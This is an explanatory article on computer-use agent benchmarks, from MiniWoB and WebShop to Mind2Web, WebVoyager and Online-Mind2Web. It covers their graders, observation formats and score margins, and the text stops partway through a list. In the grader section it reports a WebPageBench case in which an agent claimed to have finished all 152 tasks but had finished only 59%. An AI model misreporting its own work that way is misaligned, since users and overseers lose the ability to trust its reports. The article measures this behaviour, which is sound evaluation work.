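# Benchmarks for computer-use agents: Mind2Web, WebArena, OSWorld and the gap between consumer tasks and professional software

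## What a computer-use benchmark consists of

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the code around it, that operates software by reading its state and issuing actions. It takes an instruction in ordinary language and works in a browser, on a phone or on a desktop, usually through the same graphical user interface (GUI) of windows, menus and buttons that people use. A computer-use benchmark is a fixed set of such instructions, with a place to carry them out and a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. Researchers have built these benchmarks since 2017, and three serve as reference points for most of the others. Mind2Web (2023) uses tasks recorded on real websites, WebArena (2023) uses self-hosted copies of websites, and OSWorld (2024) provides a full desktop.

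### The agent loop

Suppose the instruction is to move a dentist appointment from Thursday to Friday. The agent receives a screenshot of the calendar at the start and a new screenshot after each action. It double-clicks the Thursday entry, which opens an editing window, then clicks the date field, types Friday's date and clicks Save. When the appointment appears under Friday, the agent issues a special action that ends the run.

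Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write one turn of this loop as $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i)$. At step $t$, the agent's policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$ given the instruction $i$ and the current observation $o_t$. The observation is only a partial view of the computer's state. For example, a screenshot shows the window in front but not every running process, so agents usually need some memory of earlier steps. The loop repeats until the agent ends it or runs out of steps. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWORLD*, allowed 15 steps in their first experiments and let the agent stop by declaring the task either done or impossible.

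Grounding is the step of finding the right element or screen position for an intended action. Once an agent decides to click Save, it has to locate the button. An agent with a sound plan can still fail at this step, for instance by clicking a few pixels too low and opening the wrong appointment.

### Five parts and a harness

*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, defines a task as an environment, an initial state, an instruction and a verification function. A benchmark also needs a format for what the agent sees and how it acts, and a method for combining the results into a single score.

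| Part | What it settles | In the calendar task |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Where the agent works, and from what starting state | A calendar program with the appointment on Thursday |
| Task set | Which instructions the agent receives | "Move the dentist appointment to Friday", among several hundred others |
| Observation and action format | What the agent sees and what it can do | Screenshots in, mouse and keyboard actions out |
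| Grader | Whether the agent did the task | A script that looks up the appointment in the calendar's data |
| Reported score | How the verdicts combine into one figure | The share of tasks passed |

A harness connects the model to the benchmark and consists of the code, tools, prompts and step limit used in a particular run. Two laboratories can test the same model on the same tasks and publish different scores because their harnesses differ. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a score as the output of a pipeline rather than a direct observation of ability.

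Some graders compare the agent's actions with a recorded path, some match its answer against a reference answer, and some use another model to judge the screenshots. Execution-based graders check the resulting state of the environment, regardless of how the agent reached it. In the calendar task, a drag from Thursday to Friday would pass, and so would a typed date.

An agent's report that it has finished is a poor substitute for any of these. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) uses six mock websites that log every meaningful event, such as an item being added to a basket, and compares the log with what agents reported. One combination of model and harness reported finishing all 152 tasks, but the log showed that it had finished only 59% of them.

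### What the agent sees

Web agents can read a page as text in two forms. The DOM (document object model) is the browser's full tree of page elements, which a harness usually passes to the agent as HTML. The accessibility tree is a shorter description, made for tools such as screen readers, that lists each element's role, label and state. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field for a parcel's weight took more than 100 lines of HTML but a few lines in the accessibility tree.

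A longer observation of the page can help a strong model and hurt a weaker one. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, ran 15 model configurations on the 330 tasks of WorkArena L1, the basic level of a benchmark set in the business platform ServiceNow. The accessibility tree averaged about 6,700 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per step, and the HTML about 56,700. At high reasoning settings, GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 55.8% with the tree to 73.3% with HTML, while that of the smaller open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%. Enomoto and colleagues' error analysis suggests that a strong model could use layout data in the HTML to infer that one element covered another, while the weak model more often named elements that did not exist. The gap between the two models was 9 points with the tree and 46 with HTML, so a ranking of models depends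 partly on the observation format.

Text descriptions of the screen can also be incomplete, because many websites carry incomplete accessibility data. The problem is worse on the desktop. Sager and colleagues describe Windows accessibility data as often sparse, because applications use many different interface toolkits and some are old. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) also found that adding the accessibility tree to screenshots sharply increased the time per task, though the effect varied by application.

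A screenshot shows what a person would see and requires no special support from the software, but the agent has to identify each element and work out exactly where to click. Many harnesses supply both screenshots and structured text such as the DOM. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 934 generated web tasks and measured 75.9% accuracy with screenshots and the DOM together, against 59.2% with the DOM alone.

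### What the agent can do

With element selection, the agent names an item from the text description, as in `fill('12', 'hello')`, which types a word into element number 12. The agent doesn't need screen coordinates, but this works only where the description is complete. Mouse and keyboard actions such as `click(300, 540)` work in any program with a visible interface and cover dragging and right-clicking, but the agent must locate its targets precisely on the screen. A third option is code, where the agent writes a script or calls an application's commands and may not use the interface at all.

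*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could use only the screen with agents that could use only a prepared set of commands for each application. Both kinds attempted the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same instructions, starting states and graders. The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks in full. The best command agent, running the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%, which rose to 69.3% after the researchers filled gaps in the command set. These repairs drew on the graders' requirements, so 69.3% is an upper limit rather than a fair score, but the increase indicates that much of the original shortfall came from the command set rather than the model.

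Which method did better also depended on the kind of work. Commands did better in computer-aided design (67.3% against 46.9%), where the result is a structured file, while the screen did better on web tasks (88.2% against 35.3%). Commands are faster. On 343 tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), a command-line agent averaged 141 seconds per task, against 288 and 622 for two screen agents, although the screen agents passed more tasks.

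Scores are hard to compare when some harnesses give the model a command line and others don't. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of personal computer tasks, deals with this by giving every model a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard.

### Recorded, self-hosted and live environments

A recorded environment consists of saved pages or screenshots from a session in which a person did the task. The agent sees one saved moment and proposes the next action, and the grader compares the proposal with what the person did. The test is inexpensive to run, and anyone can repeat it exactly years later. But the saved pages do not respond, so the agent cannot explore or recover from a mistake. If the person found the dentist appointment by clicking on the week view, an agent that uses the search box loses credit, even though searching would have worked. *OpenCUA* (2025) reduces this problem by listing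 several acceptable actions at each step.

In a self-hosted environment, the agent uses working software on the researchers' own machines. It can take any route, the grader can read the resulting state, and a saved snapshot restores the same starting point for every run. These environments offer less variety because copying a modern website in full is laborious. Yuan and colleagues add that such copies unrealistically lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays, which their own generated sites include. WorkArena is a partial exception. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) classes it as remotely hosted because its tasks run on a workplace platform outside the researchers' machines.

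Self-hosting also affects which programs a benchmark tests. OSWorld mostly uses open-source applications, which are easier to set up and to inspect from a script. It has a smaller set of Windows tasks, but for copyright reasons users have to activate that software themselves. Commercial professional software is harder to package this way.

Live environments are real websites. They are the most realistic option but the least repeatable, because sites change without notice. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks about two years after the benchmark's release and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference path. Live scores obtained months apart may therefore not be comparable. Some sites also block agents with CAPTCHAs. Researchers cannot read a shop's database to check the result, so they rely on human graders or on a judge model, which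 makes errors of its own.

### The score and its margin of error

The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent passes in full. In one of Emelyanov and colleagues' rail-booking tasks, an agent that picks the wrong fare meets six of the seven conditions but scores zero. Some benchmarks also report a partial score, the average credit earned over a task's weighted checkpoints, in which case the success rate is called binary completion. The partial score can be much higher than binary completion for the same set of runs.

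A success rate from a few hundred tasks is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. If the agent passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For an agent at 80% on 369 tasks, the size of OSWorld, the standard error is 2.1 points and the interval about plus or minus 4 points, from 76% to 84%. For an agent at 20% on 108 tasks, the standard error is 3.8 points and the interval about plus or minus 7.5, from 12.5% to 27.5%. The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the number of tasks.

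The formula is less accurate on small benchmarks. In simulations with 100 tasks, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula breaks down when success rates are near 0% or 100%. An agent that fails all of 20 tasks gets a margin of zero, as if its true success rate were certain to be 0%. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements they recommend, extends to about 16% in that case.

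Related tasks also widen the margin of error. WorkArena L1 has 330 tasks, made up of ten variations on each of 33 types. If all 330 results are independent, GPT-5.1's score of 73.3% has a margin of about 5 points. If an agent always passed or failed all ten variations of a type together, there would be only 33 independent results, and the margin would be about 15 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, and Miller gives a correction that estimates it from the results.

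Small leads between agents call for the same caution. If one agent scores 80% and another 76% on the same 369 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6 points when the scores are treated as independent, which is larger than the 4-point lead. Miller recommends comparing the two agents task by task. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 4.2 points, still slightly larger than the lead. These calculations do not account for errors from broken tasks or faulty graders, which adding more tasks does not reduce. They also do not make a task set representative of the work people do, because developers choose the tasks rather than sampling that work at random.

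### Consumer tasks and professional software tasks

A consumer task is one that most computer users could do without job-specific training, such as booking a hotel, buying shoes or changing a phone's settings. A professional software task requires a specialist application, or job-specific knowledge applied through business software. Designing a part in FreeCAD, a computer-aided design program, is a professional task because the application is specialized. Reconciling a company's accounts also counts, even in an ordinary spreadsheet, because it requires knowledge of accounting.

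Published labels do not always follow this line. Xie and colleagues sort OSWorld's single-application tasks by program, with the Chrome browser and the Thunderbird mail client under "Daily" and the image editor GIMP and the code editor VS Code under "Professional". But cropping a holiday photograph takes no training, even in GIMP. WorkArena runs on software that companies use, but ordering an item from its catalogue is much like online shopping.

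The distinction is based on the knowledge a task requires, not on its difficulty. Across the 14 model configurations that Yuan and colleagues tested, consumer transactions were among the hardest of seven categories, with an average accuracy of 48.3%, compared with 51.1% for enterprise processes. Filling a basket, applying a coupon and checking out takes many steps that depend on one another, and a single mistake can make the order wrong.

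Programming is professional work too, but researchers mostly test it separately. Sager and colleagues leave coding agents out of their survey. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual kinds of test. In SWE-bench, the agent changes the code in a software repository, and the grader runs tests on the result. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent works at a text terminal on tasks such as configuring a system or migrating a database. OSWorld overlaps slightly with both because it includes tasks in VS Code and the terminal.

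## 2017 to 2022: small synthetic pages and a simulated shop

The first computer-use benchmarks came out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Such an agent can need a huge number of attempts, so researchers wanted environments they could restart at will and score automatically. Simulated games already allowed both. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) tried to do the same with web pages, which people had made for ordinary use.

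### World of Bits and MiniWoB

World of Bits is a platform where agents use low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Shi and colleagues had to collect a large, varied set of tasks and give each one a clear reward even though the live web keeps changing. They used both real sites and synthetic pages.

On the real sites, crowd workers wrote tasks as questions in ordinary language, then demonstrated how to answer them with keyboard and mouse. The researchers saved the web traffic from these sessions and used it to build a repeatable offline version of each site.

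MiniWoB, the synthetic part, is a collection of web pages, each 160 by 210 pixels. The public version had 80 tasks when Liu, Guu and colleagues used it in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018). In most tasks, the agent clicks a named button, ticks boxes, picks a date or handles a toy inbox. A few are puzzles, such as working out the angle between two lines. A script in each page generates the instruction, enforces a time limit and computes the reward.

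### One task from instruction to reward

Take the instruction "Find the email by Ilka and forward it to Krista." Before the attempt begins, the script fills a small inbox with invented messages, picks a sender and a recipient, and puts the two names into a sentence template. The right answer is therefore fixed before the agent has done anything. The agent needs four steps:

1. Click the message from Ilka.
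2. Click the Forward button.
3. Type "Krista" into the recipient box.
4. Click Send.

The script then compares the forwarded message and its recipient with the names it picked. The reward is +1 if both match and −1 if either is wrong, however many steps the agent got right. Some of the original tasks gave partial credit, but Liu and colleagues switched it off for consistency. The script draws new names and builds a new inbox for the next attempt.

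An agent that starts by clicking at random will almost never complete all four steps, so it keeps receiving −1 and has nothing to learn from. Researchers usually dealt with this by first training the agent to copy human demonstrations, a method called behavioural cloning, and then letting it practise for reward.

### What MiniWoB++ added

Liu and colleagues built MiniWoB++ to cover difficulties that the first set lacked. In one new task, the agent must tick 5 to 12 boxes instead of at most 6. Another refers to the boxes by synonyms, so the agent can't just match words. Two form-filling tasks change the order of the fields or the layout of the page between attempts. An inbox task uses instructions paraphrased by people, such as "Email Alice the email I got from Bob". Later papers use the name MiniWoB++ for the old and new tasks together.

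Their training method reduced each demonstration to a rough pattern (click a message title, click a button, type into a box, click a button) and let the agent explore only actions that fitted it. On the long checkbox task it succeeded 84% of the time, while the same network trained by cloning and then reinforcement learning scored 0%. On the form with shuffled fields the figures were 100% and 5%. Both methods almost always failed on one new task, with success rates of 0% and 1%. The agent had to act on every matching post in a social media feed, which could take 12 steps.

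Liu and colleagues also tested their agent on a flight-search form from Alaska Airlines' mobile site, which Shi and colleagues had used earlier. They replaced the airline's server with a short stand-in program and fixed the date at 1 March 2017. The page had more than 200 elements, compared with 10 to 50 on a MiniWoB page, and a typical search took at least 11 actions. The reward included partial credit for correct fields, and their agent averaged 0.97 out of 1 after a single demonstration. The best earlier result was 0.57, from about 80 demonstrations.

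### How agents solved MiniWoB

The first agents were poor at anything beyond a click or two. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) tabulated the 2017 results by task. On a scale where 1.00 is perfect, the World of Bits agent scored 1.00 at closing a dialog box and 0.62 at clicking a named button, but 0.00 at filling in a login form. Performance on single tasks then improved quickly. *Learning to Navigate the Web*, from late 2018, reported 100% success rates on several difficult tasks without human demonstrations. Its system generated synthetic instructions to train the agent.

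Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind were the first to match people on average across the whole suite, which by then had 104 tasks. They used much the same method as Shi and colleagues, a mix of cloning and reinforcement learning, but collected about 400 times as much human data: 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people, or roughly 6,300 hours of work. The agent used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, but it read the DOM as well as the screen, and its performance fell by 75% without the DOM.

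A year later, demonstrations mattered far less. In *Synapse*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a large language model a few worked examples in its input, with no further training, and measured an average success rate of 99.2% on 64 MiniWoB++ tasks. The examples came from only 48 of those tasks, and the system looked up the most similar ones for the rest. Earlier prompting methods had reached 90.6% on 54 tasks and 92.9% on 53. Each group chose its own subset of tasks, so none of these figures is directly comparable with the 104-task result. But a suite on which agents score 99% can no longer separate good agents from better ones, and Zheng and colleagues called it "relatively simplified".

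### WebShop's catalogue and instructions

MiniWoB's pages contain only what their programmers put there. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed *WebShop* to use the untidy language of real web pages while keeping an automatic reward. They collected listings for 1,181,436 Amazon products, covering fashion, make-up, electronics, furniture and food, and used them to build a simulated shop with its own search engine.

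Crowd workers wrote the 12,087 instructions, which average about 16 words. Each worker saw one product's title, category, attributes and buying options and, without copying the title, wrote a request that should lead a shopping assistant to the product. Attributes are short phrases such as "waterproof", which the researchers extracted from product titles and descriptions and filtered by hand. The grader uses this list of attributes, but the agent never sees it.

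The shop has four kinds of page: a search page, a results page, a product page and a page of further details. The agent either types a search query or chooses a button, so it doesn't have to find anything by screen position. Pasting the whole instruction into the search box put the intended product among the first ten results only about a third of the time, and more than half the time the product was missing from all 50 results that the shop displays.

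### The reward for an imperfect purchase

An attempt ends when the agent clicks Buy. The grader then compares the purchased product with the request:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{a + o + p}{A + O + 1}$$

Here $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of attributes and options in the request, and $a$ and $o$ are the numbers of each that the purchase matches. The term $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of requirements that the purchase meets.

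The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong kind of thing. Butter and plant-based meat can both be cruelty-free and come in packs of two, for example. The factor is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on how far the nouns in the two product titles overlap and whether the categories match. (The paper's condition for 0.5 is probably a misprint. Read literally, it would halve the reward for buying exactly the intended product.)

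One of the paper's instructions asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. It contains two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. Suppose the agent finds waterproof, soft-soled sneakers for $80 but forgets to select the colour before buying. The type factor is 1, and the reward is

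$$r = 1 \cdot \frac{2 + 0 + 1}{2 + 1 + 1} = 0.75$$

WebShop reports a partial score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100, and a completion rate, which is the share of attempts with a reward of exactly 1. The attempt with the forgotten colour counts as 75 in the partial score and as a failure in the completion rate. Partial credit is also easy to get, since any sneakers under $90 would score 0.25 on price alone.

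### WebShop scores in 2022

Yao and colleagues tested agents and people on the same 500 instructions. One agent followed a fixed rule, using the full instruction as its search query and buying the first result without selecting any options. They trained another to imitate about a thousand human shopping sessions, and trained a second version of it further with reinforcement learning.

| Shopper | Partial score (out of 100) | Binary completion |
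|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation model | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| All eight crowd workers tested | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| The "experts" among them | 82.1 | 59.6% |

The extra training raised the partial score but left the share of tasks completed in full about the same. The agent visited about half as many pages per attempt and met more of the attribute, type and price requirements, but it selected the right options less often. The gap between the models and the experts was also widest on options.

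The human "experts" were crowd workers with some of the better scores in a qualifying round, not professionals. Completion ranged from 69.5% for the best worker to 10% for the worst, and Yao and colleagues attributed many of the failures to impatience. The grader also rejected reasonable synonyms, such as "easy carry" for "lightweight". When the researchers rescored 100 expert purchases by hand and accepted synonyms, the average rose from 81.5 to 89.9, so part of the gap between the experts and a perfect score came from grading errors.

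To separate searching from choosing, the researchers also wrote a program that could see the hidden reward and tried every product and option in the search results. It reached 85.4% even with the raw instruction as its query, and 87.8% with the experts' final queries. The 2022 models therefore fell short mainly in judging which product and options to pick.

### Later WebShop scores

Reinforcement learning on much larger language models eventually brought high scores. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 37% to more than 85% and cut the average number of actions per purchase from over 7 to about 4. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, reached 79.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Du, Liu and colleagues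 (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, reached 80.2% at that size and 82.6% with 7 billion parameters.

All of these scores are well above the 59.6% of the 2022 experts, but they don't all come from the same test. *TSBPO* (2026) reports 81.07% on a catalogue of 1,000 products, less than a thousandth of the original, which makes the right item much easier to find. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) used 100,000 products and human-written instructions, and its 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 28 of the first 100 instructions. The agents also differ, so catalogue size may explain only part of that gap. Models trained on the reduced form of WebShop have largely solved it, but these results don't establish that the full 2022 version is solved.

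Training on the shop itself also matters a lot. In Du and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger general model with no WebShop training, had a success rate of 35.9%. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model had a rate of 7.8%, but the same model started at 37% in the 2025 experiment, which suggests that the harness strongly affects the results. Models probably learn some of the shop's own conventions in training. *HarnessX* (2026) sorted its agents' failures on WebShop and found that 46% involved the wrong product and 17% a colour mismatch, such as treating "wine" and "red" as incompatible.

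### Why a shop, and what was missing

The WebShop paper mostly supports the idea that shopping entered the field because it was easy to simulate and score. Yao and colleagues wanted an environment with realistic language that they could collect at scale and feedback that a program could compute without paying people to judge each attempt. A shop supplies both, since a product page already lists the options and price that a grader needs. The researchers also mention buying products as a tedious job worth automating, but they did not choose shopping by surveying what people do with computers at home or at work.

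The automatic reward and the resettable state were real improvements, and later benchmarks kept them. When Yao and colleagues tested their agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites, they had to score every purchase by hand, and they tried only 100 instructions. The agents did about as well as in the simulation, fully completing 25% to 27% of the tasks on Amazon and 21% on eBay, which is good evidence that the simulated shop was a fair stand-in for real online shopping.

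The tasks were short and narrow. The longest MiniWoB++ task that Liu and colleagues listed took a perfect agent at most 13 steps, and WebShop's experts visited about 11 pages on average, always to buy one item. Benchmarks did not include whole websites with accounts, forums and order histories until the self-hosted copies of 2023. Humphreys and colleagues also noted that MiniWoB's scripted goals correspond exactly to a reward, so an agent never has to work out what somebody meant by a vague request.

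No task in either suite belonged to an occupation. The closest was a MiniWoB page with a Unix terminal, where the agent had to find and delete a file. Most of the human participants had never used a terminal and needed training first, after which they averaged 0.88. The DeepMind agent managed other typing tasks but scored zero on this one, and Humphreys and colleagues could not explain why. By 2023 the same task was routine enough that Zheng and colleagues used it as an example, in which the language model lists the files, reads the names and types the command to delete the right one.

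## 2023: Mind2Web and tasks recorded on real websites

MiniWoB and WebShop tested agents on pages that researchers had written or assembled, so a high score gave little indication of how well an agent would handle an airline's real booking form. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) built *Mind2Web* from real sites to test whether an agent could follow instructions on any website, including ones it had never seen. They recorded crowd workers carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 sites and saved every page along the way. The average task takes 7.3 actions, and the average page has 1,135 elements, compared with 38 in WebShop and 28 in MiniWoB++.

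### How the sites set the subject matter

The researchers at Ohio State University started with five broad domains: travel, shopping, service, entertainment and information. They divided these into 31 narrower domains and used a ranking of popularity in the United States to pick three to five sites in each by hand.

The published task counts follow the test splits, which separate the service and information domains from the other three. Voxel51's *mind2web multimodal test domain*, a guide to part of a later release that includes screenshots, lists 13 narrower domains within service and information, which leaves 18 for the other three.

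| Broad domains | Narrower domains | Tasks | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, shopping, entertainment | 18 | 1,438 | 61% | Compare fares from Springfield to Austin; find boys' infant pajamas under $40 |
| Service, information | 13 | 912 | 39% | Price a three-pound FedEx parcel; find a dermatologist who takes a certain insurance plan |

All of these examples, including those in the second row, are consumer tasks rather than office work. None of the five domains covers business software, which is unlikely to appear in a ranking of popular public sites. Deng and colleagues listed tasks from professionals in law, research and software development as a direction for future work, and noted that their sites were mostly American and in English.

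### Proposing and recording a task

The tasks came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker chose a site, looked at ten sample tasks and proposed up to five new ones. The proposals had to be varied, take several rounds of interaction and state a goal rather than a list of steps. The researchers had generated the samples with ChatGPT, using a prompt that asked for "practical daily tasks that a user would do" on the site. Workers could not copy the samples, but seeing them probably pushed the proposals further towards errands. The pay may have had the same effect, at five cents for a set of proposals and 80 cents for each task the worker then demonstrated successfully. Once a site had about 20 tasks, the researchers stopped offering it.

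Before recording, the worker practised the task, closed any pop-ups and returned to the home page. At each step, the worker clicked an element. The recording tool blocked the click and highlighted the element, and the worker then chose an operation, such as clicking or typing, in a separate window. The tool carried out the operation and saved the result. For actions that would affect other people, such as posting a comment or booking an appointment, the worker chose a "fake" click, which the tool recorded but did not perform.

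The researchers checked all 2,411 demonstrations. They discarded 61, reworded the instructions of 390 and removed unnecessary steps from 187. For each page they stored the HTML, a snapshot of the DOM with its layout and a rendered image, the network traffic, and a trace of the whole interaction. The network traffic could in principle let an agent explore a little, as saved traffic did in World of Bits, but the standard Mind2Web test does not use it.

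### Four scores

Mind2Web's scores compare the agent's proposed action with the recorded one.

- **Element accuracy** is the share of steps where the agent picks an acceptable element. Clicking the words inside a button has the same effect as clicking the button, so the grader finds the nearest clickable element around the recorded one and also accepts the visible elements inside it.
- **Operation F1** measures how well the words of the proposed operation match the recorded one.
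- **Step success** requires both the right element and the right operation, including any typed text.
- **Task success** requires every step of the task to succeed.

F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's words that appear in the recording, with recall $R$, the share of the recorded words that the agent produced:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the recording has "TYPE New York" and the agent proposes "TYPE New York City", then $P$ is 3/4, $R$ is 1 and $F_1$ is 0.86. The step still fails, because the text doesn't match. For a click, which has no text, $F_1$ is either 1 or 0.

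The first three scores are averaged over the steps of each task, then over tasks. At each step the agent receives the recorded history of earlier actions rather than its own, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect later steps, but it still means the task is failed. If steps were independent, an agent that got 52% of them right would complete about 1% of seven-step tasks, and one that got 95% right would complete about 70%.

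### Three splits and the MindAct baseline

Deng and colleagues trained models on 1,009 tasks from 73 sites and held out three groups of tasks for testing. The new-task split has 252 tasks on sites that also appear in the training data. The new-website split has 177 tasks on unseen sites in domains covered by the training data. The paper could be read as giving ten such sites per domain, but Zheng and colleagues report ten in total. The new-domain split has all 912 service and information tasks. The paper gives 73 sites for this split too, which is impossible because the whole dataset has only 137. Subtracting the 73 training sites and the ten sites in the new-website split leaves 54, and Voxel51's guide lists 53 for the later release.

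The models of 2023 could not easily read a page with a thousand elements, so the researchers built a two-stage agent called MindAct:

1. A cleaning script removes invisible and meaningless elements, which roughly halves the page.
2. A small language model with 86 million parameters scores each remaining element against the instruction and the earlier actions, and keeps the best 50.
3. A larger model sees these candidates in groups of up to five, each with a "none of the above" option. The chosen elements go into new groups until one is left or the model has rejected them all. The larger model also writes the operation.

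The small model kept the right element among its 50 candidates in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the split. In the remaining cases, the second stage could not select it.

| Second-stage model | Score | New task | New website | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on Mind2Web | Element accuracy | 55.1% | 42.0% | 42.1% |
| | Operation F1 | 75.7 | 65.2 | 66.5 |
| | Step success | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
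| | Task success | 5.2% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4, given three examples | Step success | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| | Task success | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

GPT-4 attempted only 50 tasks in each split for cost reasons, with ten candidates per step, so its 2.0% represents one completed task. GPT-3.5 did much worse, with a step success of 16% to 19%, partly because it kept choosing "none of the above". The smallest Flan-T5 model reached 41.0% step success on new tasks with the multiple-choice format, compared with 17.5% when it had to write out the target element.

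New domains were about as hard as new websites. Deng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty came mainly from differences in page design and interaction, since tasks in different domains share many operations. This is encouraging evidence that an agent trained to book flights could also find a doctor. It is much weaker evidence that the agent could use an accounting system, because the training and test sites were all public websites with similar search boxes, filters and forms.

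### A correct step that counts as wrong

One Mind2Web task asks the agent to compare fare types for one adult from Springfield, Illinois, to Austin, Texas, on 29 April 2023. The recording begins with four steps:

1. Type "Springfield" into the departure box.
2. Click the suggestion for Springfield, Illinois.
3. Type "Austin" into the destination box.
4. Click the suggestion for Austin, Texas.

Suppose an agent starts by clicking the departure box, intending to type next. It has chosen the right element, but "CLICK" shares no word with the recorded "TYPE Springfield", so its operation F1 is 0 and the step fails. On the live site, the click would do no harm because the agent could then type. In the recorded test, it can't, because the grader moves on to the second saved page, where "Springfield" is already in the box. If the recording has seven steps and the agent matches the other six, it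 scores 86% for step success and zero for task success. An agent that fills in Austin before Springfield also fails the first step, because it chooses the wrong element.

*ScribeAgent* (2024) describes two examples of this mismatch. Its model usually clicked a text field before typing, whereas the expected action in Mind2Web was to type straight away. The grader also rejected some elements that did the same thing as the recorded one but sat deeper in the page's structure, even though equivalent elements were supposed to be allowed.

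Recorded tests can also overstate an agent's ability, because the agent always receives the correct history and never has to notice and repair its own mistakes. Their strict grading probably mattered more in 2023 and 2024. SeeAct, a GPT-4-based agent from the same university, completed 26% of 50 tasks on live sites in early 2024, while GPT-4 in MindAct had completed 2% on saved pages. The agents and task samples differed, so grading can explain only part of the gap.

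Researchers still use the recorded steps. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) tested its method on about 6,000 of them across the three splits, but also ran agents in interactive environments. Android in the Wild, a phone dataset from the same period, also relies on recordings.

### WebVoyager and the live web

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent and a live benchmark of the same name. The benchmark covers 15 sites, including Amazon, Booking, Google Flights, ESPN, GitHub and the research archive ArXiv. The researchers left out sites that required a login or a CAPTCHA. They rewrote some Mind2Web tasks as seeds, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more in the same style, and checked by hand that the answers were on the sites. The benchmark has 643 tasks, with at least 40 per site.

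The agent saw screenshots in which a script had drawn a numbered box around each clickable element. It had up to 15 steps and finished by giving a written answer. Of the tasks, 22.3% had a stable reference answer. The rest were open-ended, had many valid answers or depended on changing facts such as ticket prices, so the main measure was human judgement of the whole run.

By that measure the GPT-4 agent succeeded on 59.1% of tasks. A version that read the accessibility tree instead of screenshots reached 40.1%. It did much worse than the screenshot version on sites with calendars and similar controls. On Google Flights, for example, it scored 7.1%, compared with 59.5% for the screenshot version.

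Hongliang He and colleagues also tried GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, as an automatic judge. They gave it the task, the agent's answer and some or all of the screenshots. On 300 tasks, its verdicts matched human judgments 75.3% of the time with only the last screenshot and 85.3% with all of them. But the choice of judge could change a score considerably. When GPT-4o drove the agent, GPT-4V passed 55.5% of the runs and GPT-4o passed 64.1%. Claude 3 Opus also passed more of its own runs than GPT-4V did, 61.6% compared with 52.8%.

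WebVoyager became the usual live test for new web agents. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) reports a score of 73.1% for the agent Agent-E. By early 2025, developers were reporting nearly 90% for both the open-source agent Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator.

### Online-Mind2Web's task selection

Xue and colleagues, from the Ohio State group and the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that agents were that good. They wrote a deliberately simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without using the site any further. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. Much of the benchmark therefore required a search engine more than skill at operating websites.

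Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Nearly half of the original tasks they checked had gone stale, as described earlier, so they could not simply reuse the old set. They dropped tasks that were ambiguous, impossible or behind strong bot protection, and assembled the new set from four sources:

- 167 original Mind2Web tasks, chosen to be as different from one another as possible
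- 24 Mind2Web tasks that they rewrote
- 34 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, a smaller live test that checks whether an agent reaches certain addresses or page elements
- 75 new tasks on high-traffic sites

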